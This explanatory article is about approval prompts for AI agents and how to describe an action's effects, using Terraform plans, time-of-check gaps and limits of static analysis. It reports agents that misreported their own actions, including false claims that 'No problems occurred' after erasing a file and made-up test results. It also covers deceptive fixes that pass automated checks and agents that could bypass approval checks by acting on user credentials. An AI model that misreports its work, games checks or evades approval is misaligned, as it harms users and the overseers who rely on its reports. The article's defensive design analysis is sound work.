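# Describing proposed agent actions by their consequences rather than their mechanics

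## Commands, effects and approval prompts

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a shell (a text interface for typing commands), a web browser, a database or an email service. Most agent products ask for permission before at least some actions, and the request usually shows the command to be run. A consequence description shows what the command would change, in terms that matter to the person deciding. These might be the files that would be deleted, the people who would receive a message, or the sum that would leave an account. Database and server administrators have used such previews for years. Agents request approval many times a day, including from people who never learned to read the commands.

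A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, gives it a list of available tools, finds any structured tool request in its output, runs the tool and returns the result. The model then produces its next request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes coding sessions that run to hundreds of these rounds, on the user's machine and with the user's privileges.

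A tool call is a request consisting of a tool's name and some arguments. The example call in *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, has the name `get_weather` and a single argument, the location New York. This call is easy to understand. A shell tool may also take a single argument, but that argument is a program, which can be any length and can start other programs.

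An approval prompt is a message that asks someone to allow or refuse a proposed action. Products differ in when they show one. With its usual settings, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, edits files and runs commands inside the working folder without asking, but asks for approval before editing files elsewhere or using the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The approver, whoever decides on the request, is a person by default, but a setting sends eligible requests to a second model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a model has been the default approver in new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026.

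The standard advises showing the user a tool's inputs before calling it, to prevent accidental or malicious data leaks, and asking for confirmation of sensitive operations. An earlier version, Model Context Protocol (2025), goes further, calling for users to "explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". Seeing the inputs is enough to understand what the weather tool will do, but often not what a shell command will do.

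### The same action as command and as effect

Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt from Codex that shows how much more complicated a command can be than its effect. A user asked the agent to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in one file. For approval, Codex displayed a multi-line shell script. The script checks that the file exists, prints an error and quits if it doesn't, makes the replacement with an editing command, `sed -i`, and then searches the file for both words to confirm the result. Its effect is to change the first line of a two-line file from "hello" to "replaced". The prompt also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, which would let through every later edit made with that command, on any file.

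The Codex script looks alarming but does almost nothing. It is worse when a destructive command looks routine. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove build files and recompile a project. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which programmers type without thinking. But `make` looks up the meaning of "clean" in the project's Makefile. In one project "clean" might delete the folder `build/`, whose contents the next compile recreates, while in another it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and its version history. The two approval prompts would be identical, so reading them more carefully wouldn't help. An approver could open the Makefile, but it might call other scripts or a compiled program that is hard to read.

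The table pairs commands with their effects for five kinds of action. The file and database rows follow examples from Wu and colleagues, and the other three are invented.

| Action | What the approval prompt shows | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting files | `make clean && make` | In one project, build files that the next compile recreates; in another, the source code and its history |
| Changing a database | `make migrate` | The migration runs, and three tables disappear as well |
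| Sending a message | `send_email(to="team-leads@example.com", attach="q3.xlsx")` | 46 people receive the spreadsheet, nine of them at another company |
| Paying | `pay_invoice(id="INV-2041")` | €4,800 leaves the company's account for a supplier it has never paid before |
| Replacing a cloud resource | `update_server(name="db-1", disk="fast")` | The provider deletes the running server and starts an empty one, because it cannot change the disk type in place |

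The database row comes from a test task in which the user had asked for exactly that command. Claude Code's model approver received the command but no information about its effects. It allowed the command, which deleted the tables.

What the prompt leaves out varies from row to row. The email call gives the full address but doesn't identify the people behind it. The payment call gives a reference number instead of the two facts a payer would want. In the cloud example, the word "update" is used for an action that includes a deletion. Some calls leave out very little. An agent that edits a file through a dedicated editing tool has to supply the new text in the call, as Wu and colleagues point out. The call therefore shows nearly all of the effect. Shell commands leave out the most, which is why most of the research so far concerns them.

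A harness can't reliably prevent an effect by matching the text of commands, because many different commands have the same effect. To prevent deletion, a harness that blocks `rm`, the standard delete command, must also block `unlink`, `find -delete`, a one-line Python program and many others. Even when the effect is known, the approver has to compare it with the user's request, because deleting a folder may be exactly what the user asked for at one time and a disaster at another.

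### The 290 public reports

Zhong and colleagues assembled the best available collection of cases in which this went wrong, with 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were issues on GitHub, the site where programmers host code and report bugs. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blogs (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of an attack, and 83 as weaknesses not yet shown to cause damage.

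The researchers first worked through 100 reports by hand to settle on categories for the labelling. They then had an agent label all 290, to check the first 100 and produce draft labels for the rest. They reviewed the agent's output by hand and adjusted their definitions as they went.

In 68% of the incidents and attacks where the agent's reaction is clear, it carried on as though nothing had happened. In 21% it acknowledged the harm in its output, and in 11% it gave a false account, with made-up test results in one case. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. So it would be unwise to rely on the agent that proposed an action to report what the action did.

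In 31 of the 290 reports, the approval prompt did not reveal the command's effect. Some of these prompts showed dense one-line scripts. Others showed short, bland commands such as `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code is in the file. In 80 reports, users had switched the prompts off altogether, a setting nicknamed "YOLO mode". Zhong and colleagues link the two problems, arguing that a long run of uninformative prompts drives people to stop reading them. That seems plausible, but we can't infer from a count of reports that one caused the other. As a remedy, they built YoloFS, a file system that reports effects itself.

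These reports are good evidence that uninformative prompts have contributed to real losses, but poor evidence of how often this happens, because people write public reports when something has gone badly wrong and they have noticed it. The collection leaves out approvals that ended well, so we can't use the 31 in 290 figure to estimate how often a prompt misleads in ordinary use. It also leaves out harm that nobody discovered. The user noticed at once in 83% of the cases where the user's awareness is clear, but users who never notice harm don't report it. (The cases in which the affected user stayed unaware came from security researchers.) The 68% figure probably makes the problem look worse than it is, since people have little reason to report an agent that spots and repairs its own mistake. Seven in ten reports came from GitHub, so the sample also leans towards programmers and the products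 they use most.

### How often people say yes

In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the share at 93%.

Anthropic takes the newer figure to suggest that many users approve prompts by reflex, but grants that most prompts are likely for safe, routine commands. That concession seriously weakens the inference. If 97 of every 100 proposed commands were harmless, a perfectly attentive approver would approve 97% of them. Inferring inattention from the approval rate requires knowing how many of the approved commands should have been refused, which the rate doesn't show. Anthropic published the figure in a post arguing that a model should take over from manual prompts.

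For comparison, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, according to the same post. A plan describes in ordinary prose what the agent intends to do, so perhaps people push back when they can judge what they are shown. But rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a different one, so it doesn't necessarily mean the plan was dangerous. Experiments that slip a dangerous command in among harmless ones test attention much more directly. When Anthropic tried this, most of the paid testers approved the dangerous command.

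Users approve many commands in advance, so no prompt appears when those commands run. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allows certain shell commands without asking. Rules that allow anything run through Python or Node, which are often used to run scripts, are common, and Anthropic considers them practically equivalent to allowing every command. A user who writes such a rule approves many effects before any of them can be described.

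### Where a description can come from

Anyone who wants to put the effects into the prompt has to obtain them before they become final. There are four sources.

- A declared effect comes from the tool's author, who states in advance what the tool can do, for instance that it is destructive.
- A computed effect comes from working through the action, the current state and the tool's rules, as when a program lists the files that match a deletion pattern and leaves them in place.
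- An observed effect comes from running the action on a copy, or in a state that one can restore, and recording what changed.
- A predicted effect is what a language model expects to happen, without anyone running the action.

A tool's declaration, a trial run and a model's prediction can describe the same command quite differently. Suppose `make clean` deletes `build/` in one project and `src/` in another. A declaration attached to the shell tool could hardly be more specific than "may delete files", which is true of both projects but too vague to be useful. A trial run on a copy of each project would show which directory is deleted. A model might well predict this if it had read the Makefile, but it would be guessing if it had seen only the command.

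Whichever source supplies the description, the approver must still be able to see the raw command. The command is the exact text that will run, and it is what the approver authorizes, even if the description is wrong. Descriptions can be wrong in different ways depending on their source. A tool's author may mislabel it, which is why clients that follow the Model Context Protocol must treat such labels as untrusted unless they trust the server that provides them. A computed effect is out of date if the files change between the preview and the real run. Wu and colleagues warn that a program that has been observed may behave differently the next time, or may detect that it is running in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what it can reach) and delay its harmful actions until later. A model's prediction may also be mistaken.

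Descriptions written by the agent deserve particular suspicion. The model that approves actions in Claude Code receives the user's messages and the bare tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose and its descriptions of its calls so that the agent cannot persuade the model to approve an action. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool results, the model did worse on a test set of actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. This evidence concerns a model, but a reassuring label above a destructive command could probably mislead a person too.

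Sometimes the mistake is visible in the command itself. One agent in Zhong and colleagues' collection tried to delete a file named with a single tilde and deleted the user's home directory instead, because an unescaped tilde is shell shorthand for that directory. A description based on the agent's intention would have mentioned only one file, but anyone who knew the shell could have caught the error by reading the command. Even the system that Wu and colleagues built around observed effects gives its approver, a model, both the raw command and a report of what it did.

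## When an effect can be known before execution

The effect of `make clean` depends on the Makefile as well as on the command. More generally, an effect depends on the action, on the state of the system at the time, and on whatever comes in from outside while the action runs:

*s′* = *T*(*s*, *a*, *w*)

Here *s* is the state before the action, including files, account balances and who has received which data. The action is *a*, and *w* is outside input, such as the time, random numbers, and what other people and systems do. *T* is the tool's rule for producing the next state, *s′*, from *s*, *a* and *w*. The effect is the difference between *s* and *s′*. STRIPS, an early planning language, described actions by the conditions they require and the effects they produce, and *Contract2Tool* (2026) applies the same idea to the tools that agents call.

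### Four conditions for a correct preview

A preview has to use stand-ins for everything except the action. It starts from the state as some program read it (*r*), applies that program's own model of the tool (*P*), and guesses the outside inputs (*g*). Let *s*₀ be the true state at the time of the preview and *s*₁ the true state when the action runs. The preview is then *P*(*r*, *a*, *g*), while the real result is *T*(*s*₁, *a*, *w*). Replacing one stand-in at a time leads from the first expression to the second, and each step needs a condition:

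1. *P*(*r*, *a*, *g*) = *P*(*s*₀, *a*, *g*) if the state that the preview read is accurate.
2. *P*(*s*₀, *a*, *g*) = *T*(*s*₀, *a*, *g*) if its model of the tool is right.
3. *T*(*s*₀, *a*, *g*) = *T*(*s*₀, *a*, *w*) if the outside inputs are fixed in advance or make no difference.
4. *T*(*s*₀, *a*, *w*) = *T*(*s*₁, *a*, *w*) if nothing relevant changes before execution.

If all four equations hold, the preview is correct. It can also be correct by luck, since two errors can cancel out. The equations only have to hold for the effects the preview lists. For example, a list of files to delete doesn't become wrong just because the clock has advanced.

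Agents often get the current state wrong. *StateMirror* (2026), a study of coding agents, counts a tool call as hallucinated if it depends on a false assumption about the current workspace, such as that a missing file or package is present. Programs that preview an action's effects can make the same kind of mistake. For example, a program that reads from an out-of-date copy of a database might report that a deletion will remove ten rows when it would actually remove twelve.

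A wrong model of the tool is harder to notice. *Caruca* (2025) describes Shseer, a program that works out what a shell script would do to files without running it. Shseer needs a complete specification of every command in the script, including how the command changes the file system from each starting state. If the specification of `cp`, the copy command, left out that it overwrites an existing file of the same name, the preview would list a new file without showing that the existing file's contents would be lost.

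Outside inputs can make a predicted effect wrong even when the state and the model are right. A script that downloads and runs an installer will do whatever the file contains at that moment, and the server may send a different file the next time. The passage of time can also change an effect. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents on web pages that change while the agent is deciding what to do. In one task, the agent reads a valid one-time login code but takes so long that the code expires before the agent submits it.

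In another of their tasks, the last condition fails. The user wants a ticket if it costs $600 or less, and the agent decides to buy one at $500, but the price rises to $700 before it clicks. The button looks the same, but the same click now makes a purchase the user ruled out. All ten agents tested failed on at least one of the three kinds of change: moving page elements, changing data and expiring steps.

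The derivation also assumes that the previewed action is the one that runs, which hasn't always been true in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, that let one of three agent products do something an approval didn't cover. In 12 of them, nothing changed between approval and execution. For example, Cursor, a coding tool, displayed a command but hid some of its arguments, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, could run an approved command in a different directory. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script.

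### What Rice's theorem rules out

A shell command can be an arbitrary program, and there is a mathematical limit on how good a preview of arbitrary programs can be. Suppose an analyser could read any script and always determine correctly whether running it would delete `src/`. Someone could then write a script that runs the analyser on the script's own text. If the answer is "deletes", the script does nothing, and if the answer is "does not delete", it deletes `src/`. The analyser is wrong in both cases, so no such analyser can exist.

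In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no analyser can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none does. So no analyser can decide, for every script, whether it emails anyone, spends money or ever finishes. In *Static Program Analysis* (2024), a textbook on working out what programs do without running them, Møller and Schwartzbach conclude that automated reasoning about software generally has to involve approximation.

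The theorem applies only to analysers that must handle every program, and an analyser can easily determine the effect of a command like `rm build/a.o`. But agents also propose scripts that download code or assemble commands from variables, and an attacker may write a script to fool the analyser. A general analyser has to do at least one of three things: overstate the effects, miss some of them, or answer "unknown".

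An over-approximation is a list of every effect a script could have, possibly including some it couldn't. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes one for the scripts in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. It uses abstract interpretation, which runs a script on summaries of values instead of actual values, such as a range for a number or a pattern covering every possible file path. If a script deletes a file whose path is `build/` followed by unknown text, the analyser might report "may delete anything in `build/`". Because the list never misses an effect, it is a good basis for automatic refusal. It is less useful to a person, because the report widens to "may delete any file" when the path is completely unknown.

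An under-approximation lists only effects that the script can have, but may omit some. Recording a single trial run produces an under-approximation because the script may contain branches that didn't run. I would worry more about omissions than about false alarms in an approval prompt, since a short list of harmless effects looks complete. Some practical tools make both kinds of error. ABash, an analyser for Bash scripts, has found bugs in open-source projects, but according to *ShellFuzzer* (2024), it isn't guaranteed to catch every problem or avoid false alarms, because the shell is so dynamic.

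Allowing "unknown" as an answer avoids the theorem, but an analyser could then give that answer every time. Its usefulness depends on how rarely the analyser needs it and on what happens next. OpenClaw's documentation, *Exec approvals*, describes how the product tries to identify the one local script file that a command will run, so that the approval also covers the file's contents. If there is no single such file, as with many package scripts, OpenClaw refuses to run the command on the basis of an approval. This will block some harmless work, but otherwise a person would be asked to approve effects that nobody has worked out.

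### Restricted languages and fixed tools

The other option is to give up generality. *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007), a Wellesley College lecture, lists restricted systems and conservative approximation as the practical responses to the theorem. A file pattern such as `*.tmp` belongs to a very restricted language, with no loops and no way to call another program. Matching it against a folder always finishes, so a program can list exactly the files that match at that moment.

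A fixed API, meaning a set of calls that each do one defined thing, has a similar advantage. For `pay_invoice(id="INV-2041")`, the harness can look up the invoice and state the amount and the payee, without having to reason about every program someone might write. Some results will still be missing from the preview, such as the address a cloud provider assigns to a new server. Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, marks such values as unknown in its plans. The preview also depends on accurate data and on nothing changing before the call runs.

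Systems that check a policy before any call exists often restrict it to simple tests, such as whether two values are equal, so that they can always compute an answer. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine that avoids this restriction by waiting until the agent proposes a call. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", its example policy requires that the agent has read the invoice list, that the vendor is Acme and that the amount isn't made up. By then the vendor and the amount are specific values, which a short program can check. An approval prompt also appears after the agent proposes a call, so the harness only has to determine what this call would do now. For most fixed tools, that is much easier than determining everything the tool could ever do.

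### Which effects to list

Even a perfect preview can't list every effect. Deleting a folder also changes the free disk space, the parent folder's modification date and probably a log. Other people and programs then respond to what the agent did. A nightly report fails because its input is gone, or someone forwards an email the agent sent them.

Direct effects follow from the tool's own rule, so a preview can at least try to compute them. Others' responses depend on decisions that nobody has made yet. A harness can work out that 46 people would receive a spreadsheet, but not what they would do with it, so it has to choose how far to trace the consequences. For messages, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) cautiously assumes that the recipient may already have some or all of the data during the call, even if delivery eventually fails. This assumption does not cover what the recipient does afterwards.

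The choice is important because an approver can only object to what the description includes. The closest thing to a test of this used automatic checks. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) defined safety conditions for sixteen infrastructure operations, such as deleting an artifact or granting a role, and had a database check them at the moment of writing. The check let through no unsafe writes of the kinds it covered, but it let through all five of the hazards tested that the conditions didn't mention. Similarly, a person who sees only a list of files to be deleted can't object to an email that the script also sends.

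The approval an action needs can sensibly depend on how much harm its effect could do and whether anyone could undo it. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* sorts effects this way. Reading a repository needs no approval, publishing grades needs a person to approve exactly those grades, and deleting data normally needs approval from two people.

### When the files change before approval

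Suppose an agent proposes `rm exports/*.csv`. At 10:00 the harness expands the pattern, finds 42 files, and lists them in an approval prompt. By the time the approver says yes at 10:20, another program has saved three new exports. The shell expands the pattern again when the command runs, and deletes 45 files. The preview was right at 10:00 and the command hasn't changed, but the approver never agreed to delete the three new files.

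Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, manually reviewed 66 multi-step agent tasks and found that it could occur in 56 of them, because an early tool call reads something and a later call assumes it hasn't changed. In one test environment, the gap between the two calls averaged 1.70 seconds, and combining them into a single tool cut it to 0.07 seconds. Waiting for a person can extend the gap to minutes or hours.

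The simplest remedy is for the harness to replace the pattern with the 42 names it displayed, so the three new files are not deleted. But if a program overwrites `exports/may.csv` at 10:10, the approved command still deletes data that the approver never saw. The harness can guard against this by recording a hash of each file, a short fingerprint computed from the contents that in practice changes whenever they do.

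Hashing the call's arguments solves a different problem. If the harness refuses any call whose hash differs from the approved one, the agent can't change the arguments after approval. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents ties a decision to a fingerprint of the arguments, according to Santos-Grueiro, while the approval component of LangChain, another toolkit, matches decisions to waiting calls by their position. In the example, though, the hash has to cover the expanded list, because the text `exports/*.csv` is the same at 10:00 and at 10:20.

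The lecture from UT Austin has a fuller version, for an agent that publishes a make-up quiz. The approval covers the student, the opening and closing times, a hash of the questions, and the preconditions that nobody has attempted the quiz and that it isn't already public. The approval expires after 15 minutes and works only once. Just before publishing, the program checks everything again. If anything differs, it stops and prepares a new request.

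A stricter remedy is to require that the state hasn't changed at all since the preview. Zheng and colleagues tested three options for how much of the state to compare. The last column of the table shows each applied to the CSV files.

| Requirement at the moment of writing | Harmless changes that led to a refusal | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% | Refuses after any change, even a log entry elsewhere |
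| The record that the agent read has not changed | 80% | Refuses, because the folder has three new files |
| The stated conditions for the action still hold | 0% | Deletes the 42 files if their contents are the same |

All three requirements prevented every unsafe write that the stated conditions covered. With no check, 45.5% of writes were unsafe. Checking first and writing in a separate step gave the same figure, because the researchers timed each change to fall between the check and the write. The percentages depend on the mix of changes they scripted, so they are useful for ranking the requirements, but not for predicting how often each would interfere in practice.

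Checking stated conditions missed the five unlisted hazards, even though it looks clearly best in the table. Comparing the whole record seems safer when nobody is confident of having listed every condition. However, each unnecessary refusal then requires a new preview and another prompt, which is a burden for people who already see too many prompts.

Whichever comparison the harness makes, it should record the earlier state itself. When the check relied on a version number that the model had copied into its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini, a small model, gave a different number from the one it had seen. When the program that served the data recorded the number, no decisions led to unsafe writes.

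The check and the action should also be a single step where possible. Databases can do this by making a change only if a condition holds at that instant, but a browser can't freeze a web page in the same way. Jiang and colleagues built a check that looks for page changes immediately before the click. This shortens the gap from seconds to around a tenth of a second but doesn't close it.

A document can become invalid even though its hash still matches. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) gives the example of a supplier's certificate that the issuer revokes while an agent is preparing an order. Approvals can lapse in the same way, so the final check also has to confirm that the approval is still valid.

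None of these checks helps if the agent can bypass them. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) propose that a separate program hold the password or key for the action and use it only when the approval record matches the exact item the person reviewed. They tested the record-keeping on logs of past work, not in a live system. They point out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run shell commands with access to the user's own credentials. Such an agent could skip the checking program and act directly.

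## Plans and change previews in infrastructure tools

People who manage cloud infrastructure with Terraform write configuration files describing the servers, databases and networks that should exist. Terraform then works out what to create, change or delete to get there. When an agent edits one of these files, the effect depends on what is already running, so an approver can learn very little from the edit alone. Before acting, Terraform prints a plan of the changes it would make.

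### How Terraform makes a plan

Terraform connects to each cloud platform through a provider, a plug-in that translates between Terraform and the platform's API. It keeps a state file that records which real object corresponds to each entry in the configuration. The steps below follow *terraform plan command* and *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle*, two documents from HashiCorp, the company that makes Terraform.

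1. Terraform reads the configuration and the state file.
2. It refreshes its records. The provider looks up the current settings of every object in the state file, in case someone has changed them.
3. For each object, Terraform drafts the new settings. It takes the configuration's value where there is one, and generally keeps the existing value where the platform is free to choose.
4. The provider corrects the draft, using its own rules for that type of object. It marks the values it can't predict and determines whether the platform can update the existing object or has to replace it.
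5. Terraform prints the differences, as objects to create, update, delete or replace. The command `terraform apply` then waits for a "yes" before changing anything.

In the previous section's notation, the refreshed settings are *r* (the state as the preview read it) and the provider's rules are *P* (the preview's model of the tool). Both depend on the state file, because Terraform looks up only the objects listed there. If someone removes an entry from the configuration while the object is still in the state file, Terraform plans to delete the object. If an object exists in the cloud but not in the state file, Terraform plans to create another one.

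### A small edit that deletes a database

Cloud platforms don't let users change some settings of an existing object in place. HashiCorp's *Plan Modification* explains that the provider's programmer attaches a rule called `RequiresReplace` to these settings. A variant applies only under conditions the programmer specifies. The configuration doesn't show these rules, so two edits that look equally minor can have very different effects.

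In an invented example, an agent changes one word in the entry for an online shop's database, from `encrypted = false` to `encrypted = true`. The plan might look like this:

```
  # acme_database.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "acme_database" "orders" {
      ~ address   = "10.0.4.17" -> (known after apply)
      ~ encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
      ~ id        = "db-7f3" -> (known after apply)
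        name      = "orders"
    }

  # acme_app.shop will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "acme_app" "shop" {
      ~ database_address = "10.0.4.17" -> (known after apply)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

A plain consequence sentence would be: "This deletes the live orders database and every order in it, then creates an empty, encrypted one."

Someone reviewing only the edit would see a sensible security improvement. The plan is far better, since "must be replaced" and "1 to destroy" would alert anyone who knows Terraform. But it doesn't show the orders stored in the database, because it compares only the database's settings. A reader who doesn't know this could take "1 to add, 1 to destroy" for an even swap.

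To write the consequence sentence, a harness needs information from outside the plan about whether the database is in use, whether it contains data and, ideally, whether a usable backup exists. It also needs the sequence of events. By default, Terraform destroys the old object before creating the new one, according to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*. The `create_before_destroy` setting reverses this, which could shorten the outage but wouldn't copy the orders to the new database.

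Occasionally a planned deletion leaves the real object in place. HashiCorp's guide for provider developers includes a sample warning for objects that the provider can't delete through the platform's API. For these objects, "destroy" only removes the entry from the state file, and the user has to delete the real object by hand. An approver who wanted to stop paying for a server, or to take private data offline, would need to see that warning.

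### Values that Terraform can't predict

The cloud platform assigns the new database's identifier and address when it creates the database. Until then, Terraform prints "(known after apply)" for both values. The shop's new setting is also unknown because its configuration refers to the database's address. HashiCorp's *Terraform data concepts* describes the same pattern for any resource that relies on a value from another. In a configuration with many references, one new object can leave many others with unknown values.

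Often the missing value doesn't matter much. Cloud Posse's *Error: Values Cannot Be Determined Until Apply* gives the example of adding a new server to a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers. The plan shows that Terraform will add the server but can't show its address. A team that insists on seeing the address can create the server with one configuration and add it to the load balancer with another, but this requires another approval.

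Terraform is much stricter about the number of resources. If that number depends on an unknown value, planning fails with an error, which can happen even when the number is obvious to a person. In another of Cloud Posse's examples, a random value selects either the public or the private subnets (sections of a network). Each list has two entries, so Terraform would create two resources in either case, but planning still fails. This annoys programmers but helps approvers, who may have to approve a change without seeing an address but will normally know how many databases it would delete.

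Unknown values can also cause a plan to list changes that never happen. HashiCorp documents an example with a data source, which reads information instead of managing an object. The user has added `depends_on` to make the data source wait for another resource, and that resource is about to change. Terraform therefore delays the read until the apply stage, so any value that depends on the information is unknown in the plan. The example plan lists two resources to change, one of them from "some data example" to "(known after apply)". During the apply, Terraform reads the same text as before and changes only the other resource.

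This over-approximation can cause serious false alarms. If the unknown value feeds a setting that forces replacement when changed, the provider has to assume it will change and plan a replacement. False alarms can also be numerous. A reply in the forum thread *Terraform plan changes based on existence of depends_on in module* explains that adding `depends_on` to a module, a reusable group of resources, creates many dependencies at once. The remedy is to refer to the particular values needed, which gives Terraform more information during planning.

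### How closely the result must match

HashiCorp describes the provider's planning step as predicting the "approximate effect" of a change, but Terraform does not let the provider later change any value it gave as known. During the apply stage, once the objects that a resource depends on are ready, Terraform runs the planning step again for that resource. The new plan must keep every value that was known in the printed plan, but it can replace an unknown value with any value of the right type, such as any piece of text.

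The type of action can't change either. If the provider planned an update but now needs to delete and recreate the object, Terraform stops with an error, so a person who approves an update doesn't unknowingly approve a deletion.

The provider then makes the change and returns the object's resulting settings, which must again match the known values. A mismatch at this point produces an error but doesn't undo the change. The comparison also relies on the provider's own report of the result. Providers built with Terraform's original development kit are exempt from some of these errors, and HashiCorp's *Data Consistency Errors* warns that their recorded values may not match the configuration.

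The matching rule covers only what is in the plan. Terraform can also plan an action, such as running a function in AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The plan can identify the function, but the function is a program and may do things that no plan lists.

### Saved plans and drift

Suppose a team runs `terraform plan` in the morning, discusses the result, and runs `terraform apply` in the afternoon. The second command makes a new plan from whatever is in the cloud by then. HashiCorp therefore advises users to check the new plan before accepting it. If an agent adds `-auto-approve`, Terraform applies the new plan without anyone having to approve it.

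Saving the plan to a file and applying that file is safer, because Terraform will then perform only the changes listed in it. A harness could let the agent write the configuration, show the approver the saved plan, and apply the file itself. Terraform rejects a saved plan if the state file has changed since. This check misses changes that someone makes directly in the cloud, because they don't alter the state file. The harness also has to protect the plan file, which contains passwords and other sensitive values in readable form even when Terraform hides them on screen.

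Drift is a difference between the configuration and the real infrastructure. For example, someone might open a firewall port during an emergency and never update the configuration. When an agent changes a label on the same firewall a week later, the plan also includes closing the port, although the approver asked only for the label change. A consequence description should point out that the port will close, because that change appears in neither the request nor the agent's edit.

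Terraform can't detect all drift. HashiCorp calls the refresh a "best effort" because some platforms accept values that Terraform can't read back, such as certain passwords, and some have features that the Terraform provider doesn't cover yet. Drift can even begin when a platform creates an object. *RIVA* (2026), a study of drift detection with language models, notes that bugs can leave a new resource with missing or incorrect settings without producing an error.

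An agent can also switch off the refresh with `-refresh=false`. This makes planning faster, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may be incomplete or incorrect. The output can still look normal, so a harness should check which options the agent used before showing anyone the plan.

Plans sometimes report drift that nobody caused. HashiCorp's *Terraform Run Succeeds but Infrastructure Drift Appears in Subsequent Plans* describes a customer whose plans kept listing further changes, mostly to tags and other minor settings, even though the earlier changes had all succeeded. The causes included the provider's default values and automatic upgrades. The customer stopped trusting the plans and hesitated to apply changes to production systems.

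### Failures that appear only on apply

A plan can describe the intended change correctly and still fail when Terraform applies it. Planning mostly requires permission to read, so a missing permission to create or delete resources may not show up until Terraform tries to do so. An exhausted server quota may also go unnoticed until then. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) gives the example of a Terraform file that refers to an outdated machine image, which a cloud platform uses to start a server. The file passes the usual code checks but fails when the platform tries to use the image. To catch such failures, the researchers went beyond code checks and deployed model-written infrastructure templates on AWS.

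Failures like these are particularly bad halfway through a replacement. *Automated System Performance Testing at MongoDB* (2020) reports that MongoDB's engineers couldn't rely on shutting down a group of servers and immediately starting the same number again, because AWS sometimes had no capacity for them. If Terraform deletes a server and then can't create its successor, the user is left without a server, because Terraform doesn't automatically reverse completed steps. An approval prompt for a replacement should therefore mention that the deletion comes first and may be the only part that succeeds.

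### Studies of plan accuracy

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often Terraform's plans match the results. Researchers have instead looked for faults in the software that makes and carries out the plans. *Automated Bug Discovery in Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Updates with LLM Agents* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that uses a language model to search for bugs in updates to existing infrastructure. The prototype found some bugs even in simple updates, but the summary of the talk gives no rate.

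Spielmann, Zakhour and colleagues (2026) tested the core of Terraform and two similar tools, OpenTofu and Pulumi, in *Metamorphic Testing for Infrastructure-as-Code Engines*. Nobody has a list of correct results to compare against, so they generated different sequences of configurations that should all lead to the same infrastructure and checked whether they did. The tests reached 98 statements in Terraform's code that its own tests had never run, and Terraform's developers adopted three of the new test cases. The researchers also cite earlier bug reports to argue that a fault in the core can leave out a resource or remove an important one while the deployment appears to succeed. Providers supply much of what an approver reads, but the study used simulated ones to avoid the cost of real cloud services, so its results don't show how well real providers predict what a platform will do.

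An accurate plan can still be a poor basis for approval. *TerraProbe* (2026) examined repairs that language models made to security flaws in Terraform files. Only 14 of 68 real-world cases got as far as a comparison of plans. People then judged those 14, partly to catch what the researchers call deceptive fixes, which satisfy the automated check without meeting the security policy behind it. A plan shows which settings change, but a reviewer still has to work out whether the new settings achieve their purpose.

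Few comparisons were possible because many of the files couldn't produce a plan in the researchers' sandbox, even before any repair, as the providers failed to start there. With extra supporting files, 45 of the 68 cases reached the comparison. An agent working in a similar sandbox may not be able to produce the plan its approver needs.

### Previews in other infrastructure tools

Several other tools offer features called previews or dry runs, but these check very different things. CloudFormation is AWS's counterpart to Terraform, and EC2 is AWS's service for renting servers. Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform. Kubernetes runs programs across a cluster, which is a group of machines.

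| Preview | What the user learns | What may still be a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| CloudFormation change set | Which resources it would add, modify or remove, with a replacement field for each modification | Whether a resource survives, if the field reads "Conditional" |
| Azure what-if | Which resources and settings a template would create, change or delete | Some of the listed changes don't happen |
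| Kubernetes client dry run | The object that the command would submit | Whether the cluster would accept it |
| Kubernetes server dry run | The object as the cluster would store it, after adding defaults and running its checks | What the cluster does in response to the stored object |
| EC2 dry-run flag | Whether the caller has permission | The effect |

CloudFormation's replacement field is the closest match to what an approver needs, because it distinguishes an in-place update from one that deletes the resource. Its value is "True", "False" or, when the answer depends on something CloudFormation can determine only during the update, "Conditional". In the same situation, a Terraform provider has to plan for a replacement. A harness that turns change sets into sentences should write "may delete and recreate the database" for a conditional replacement of a database, since omitting "may" or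 the deletion would mislead the approver.

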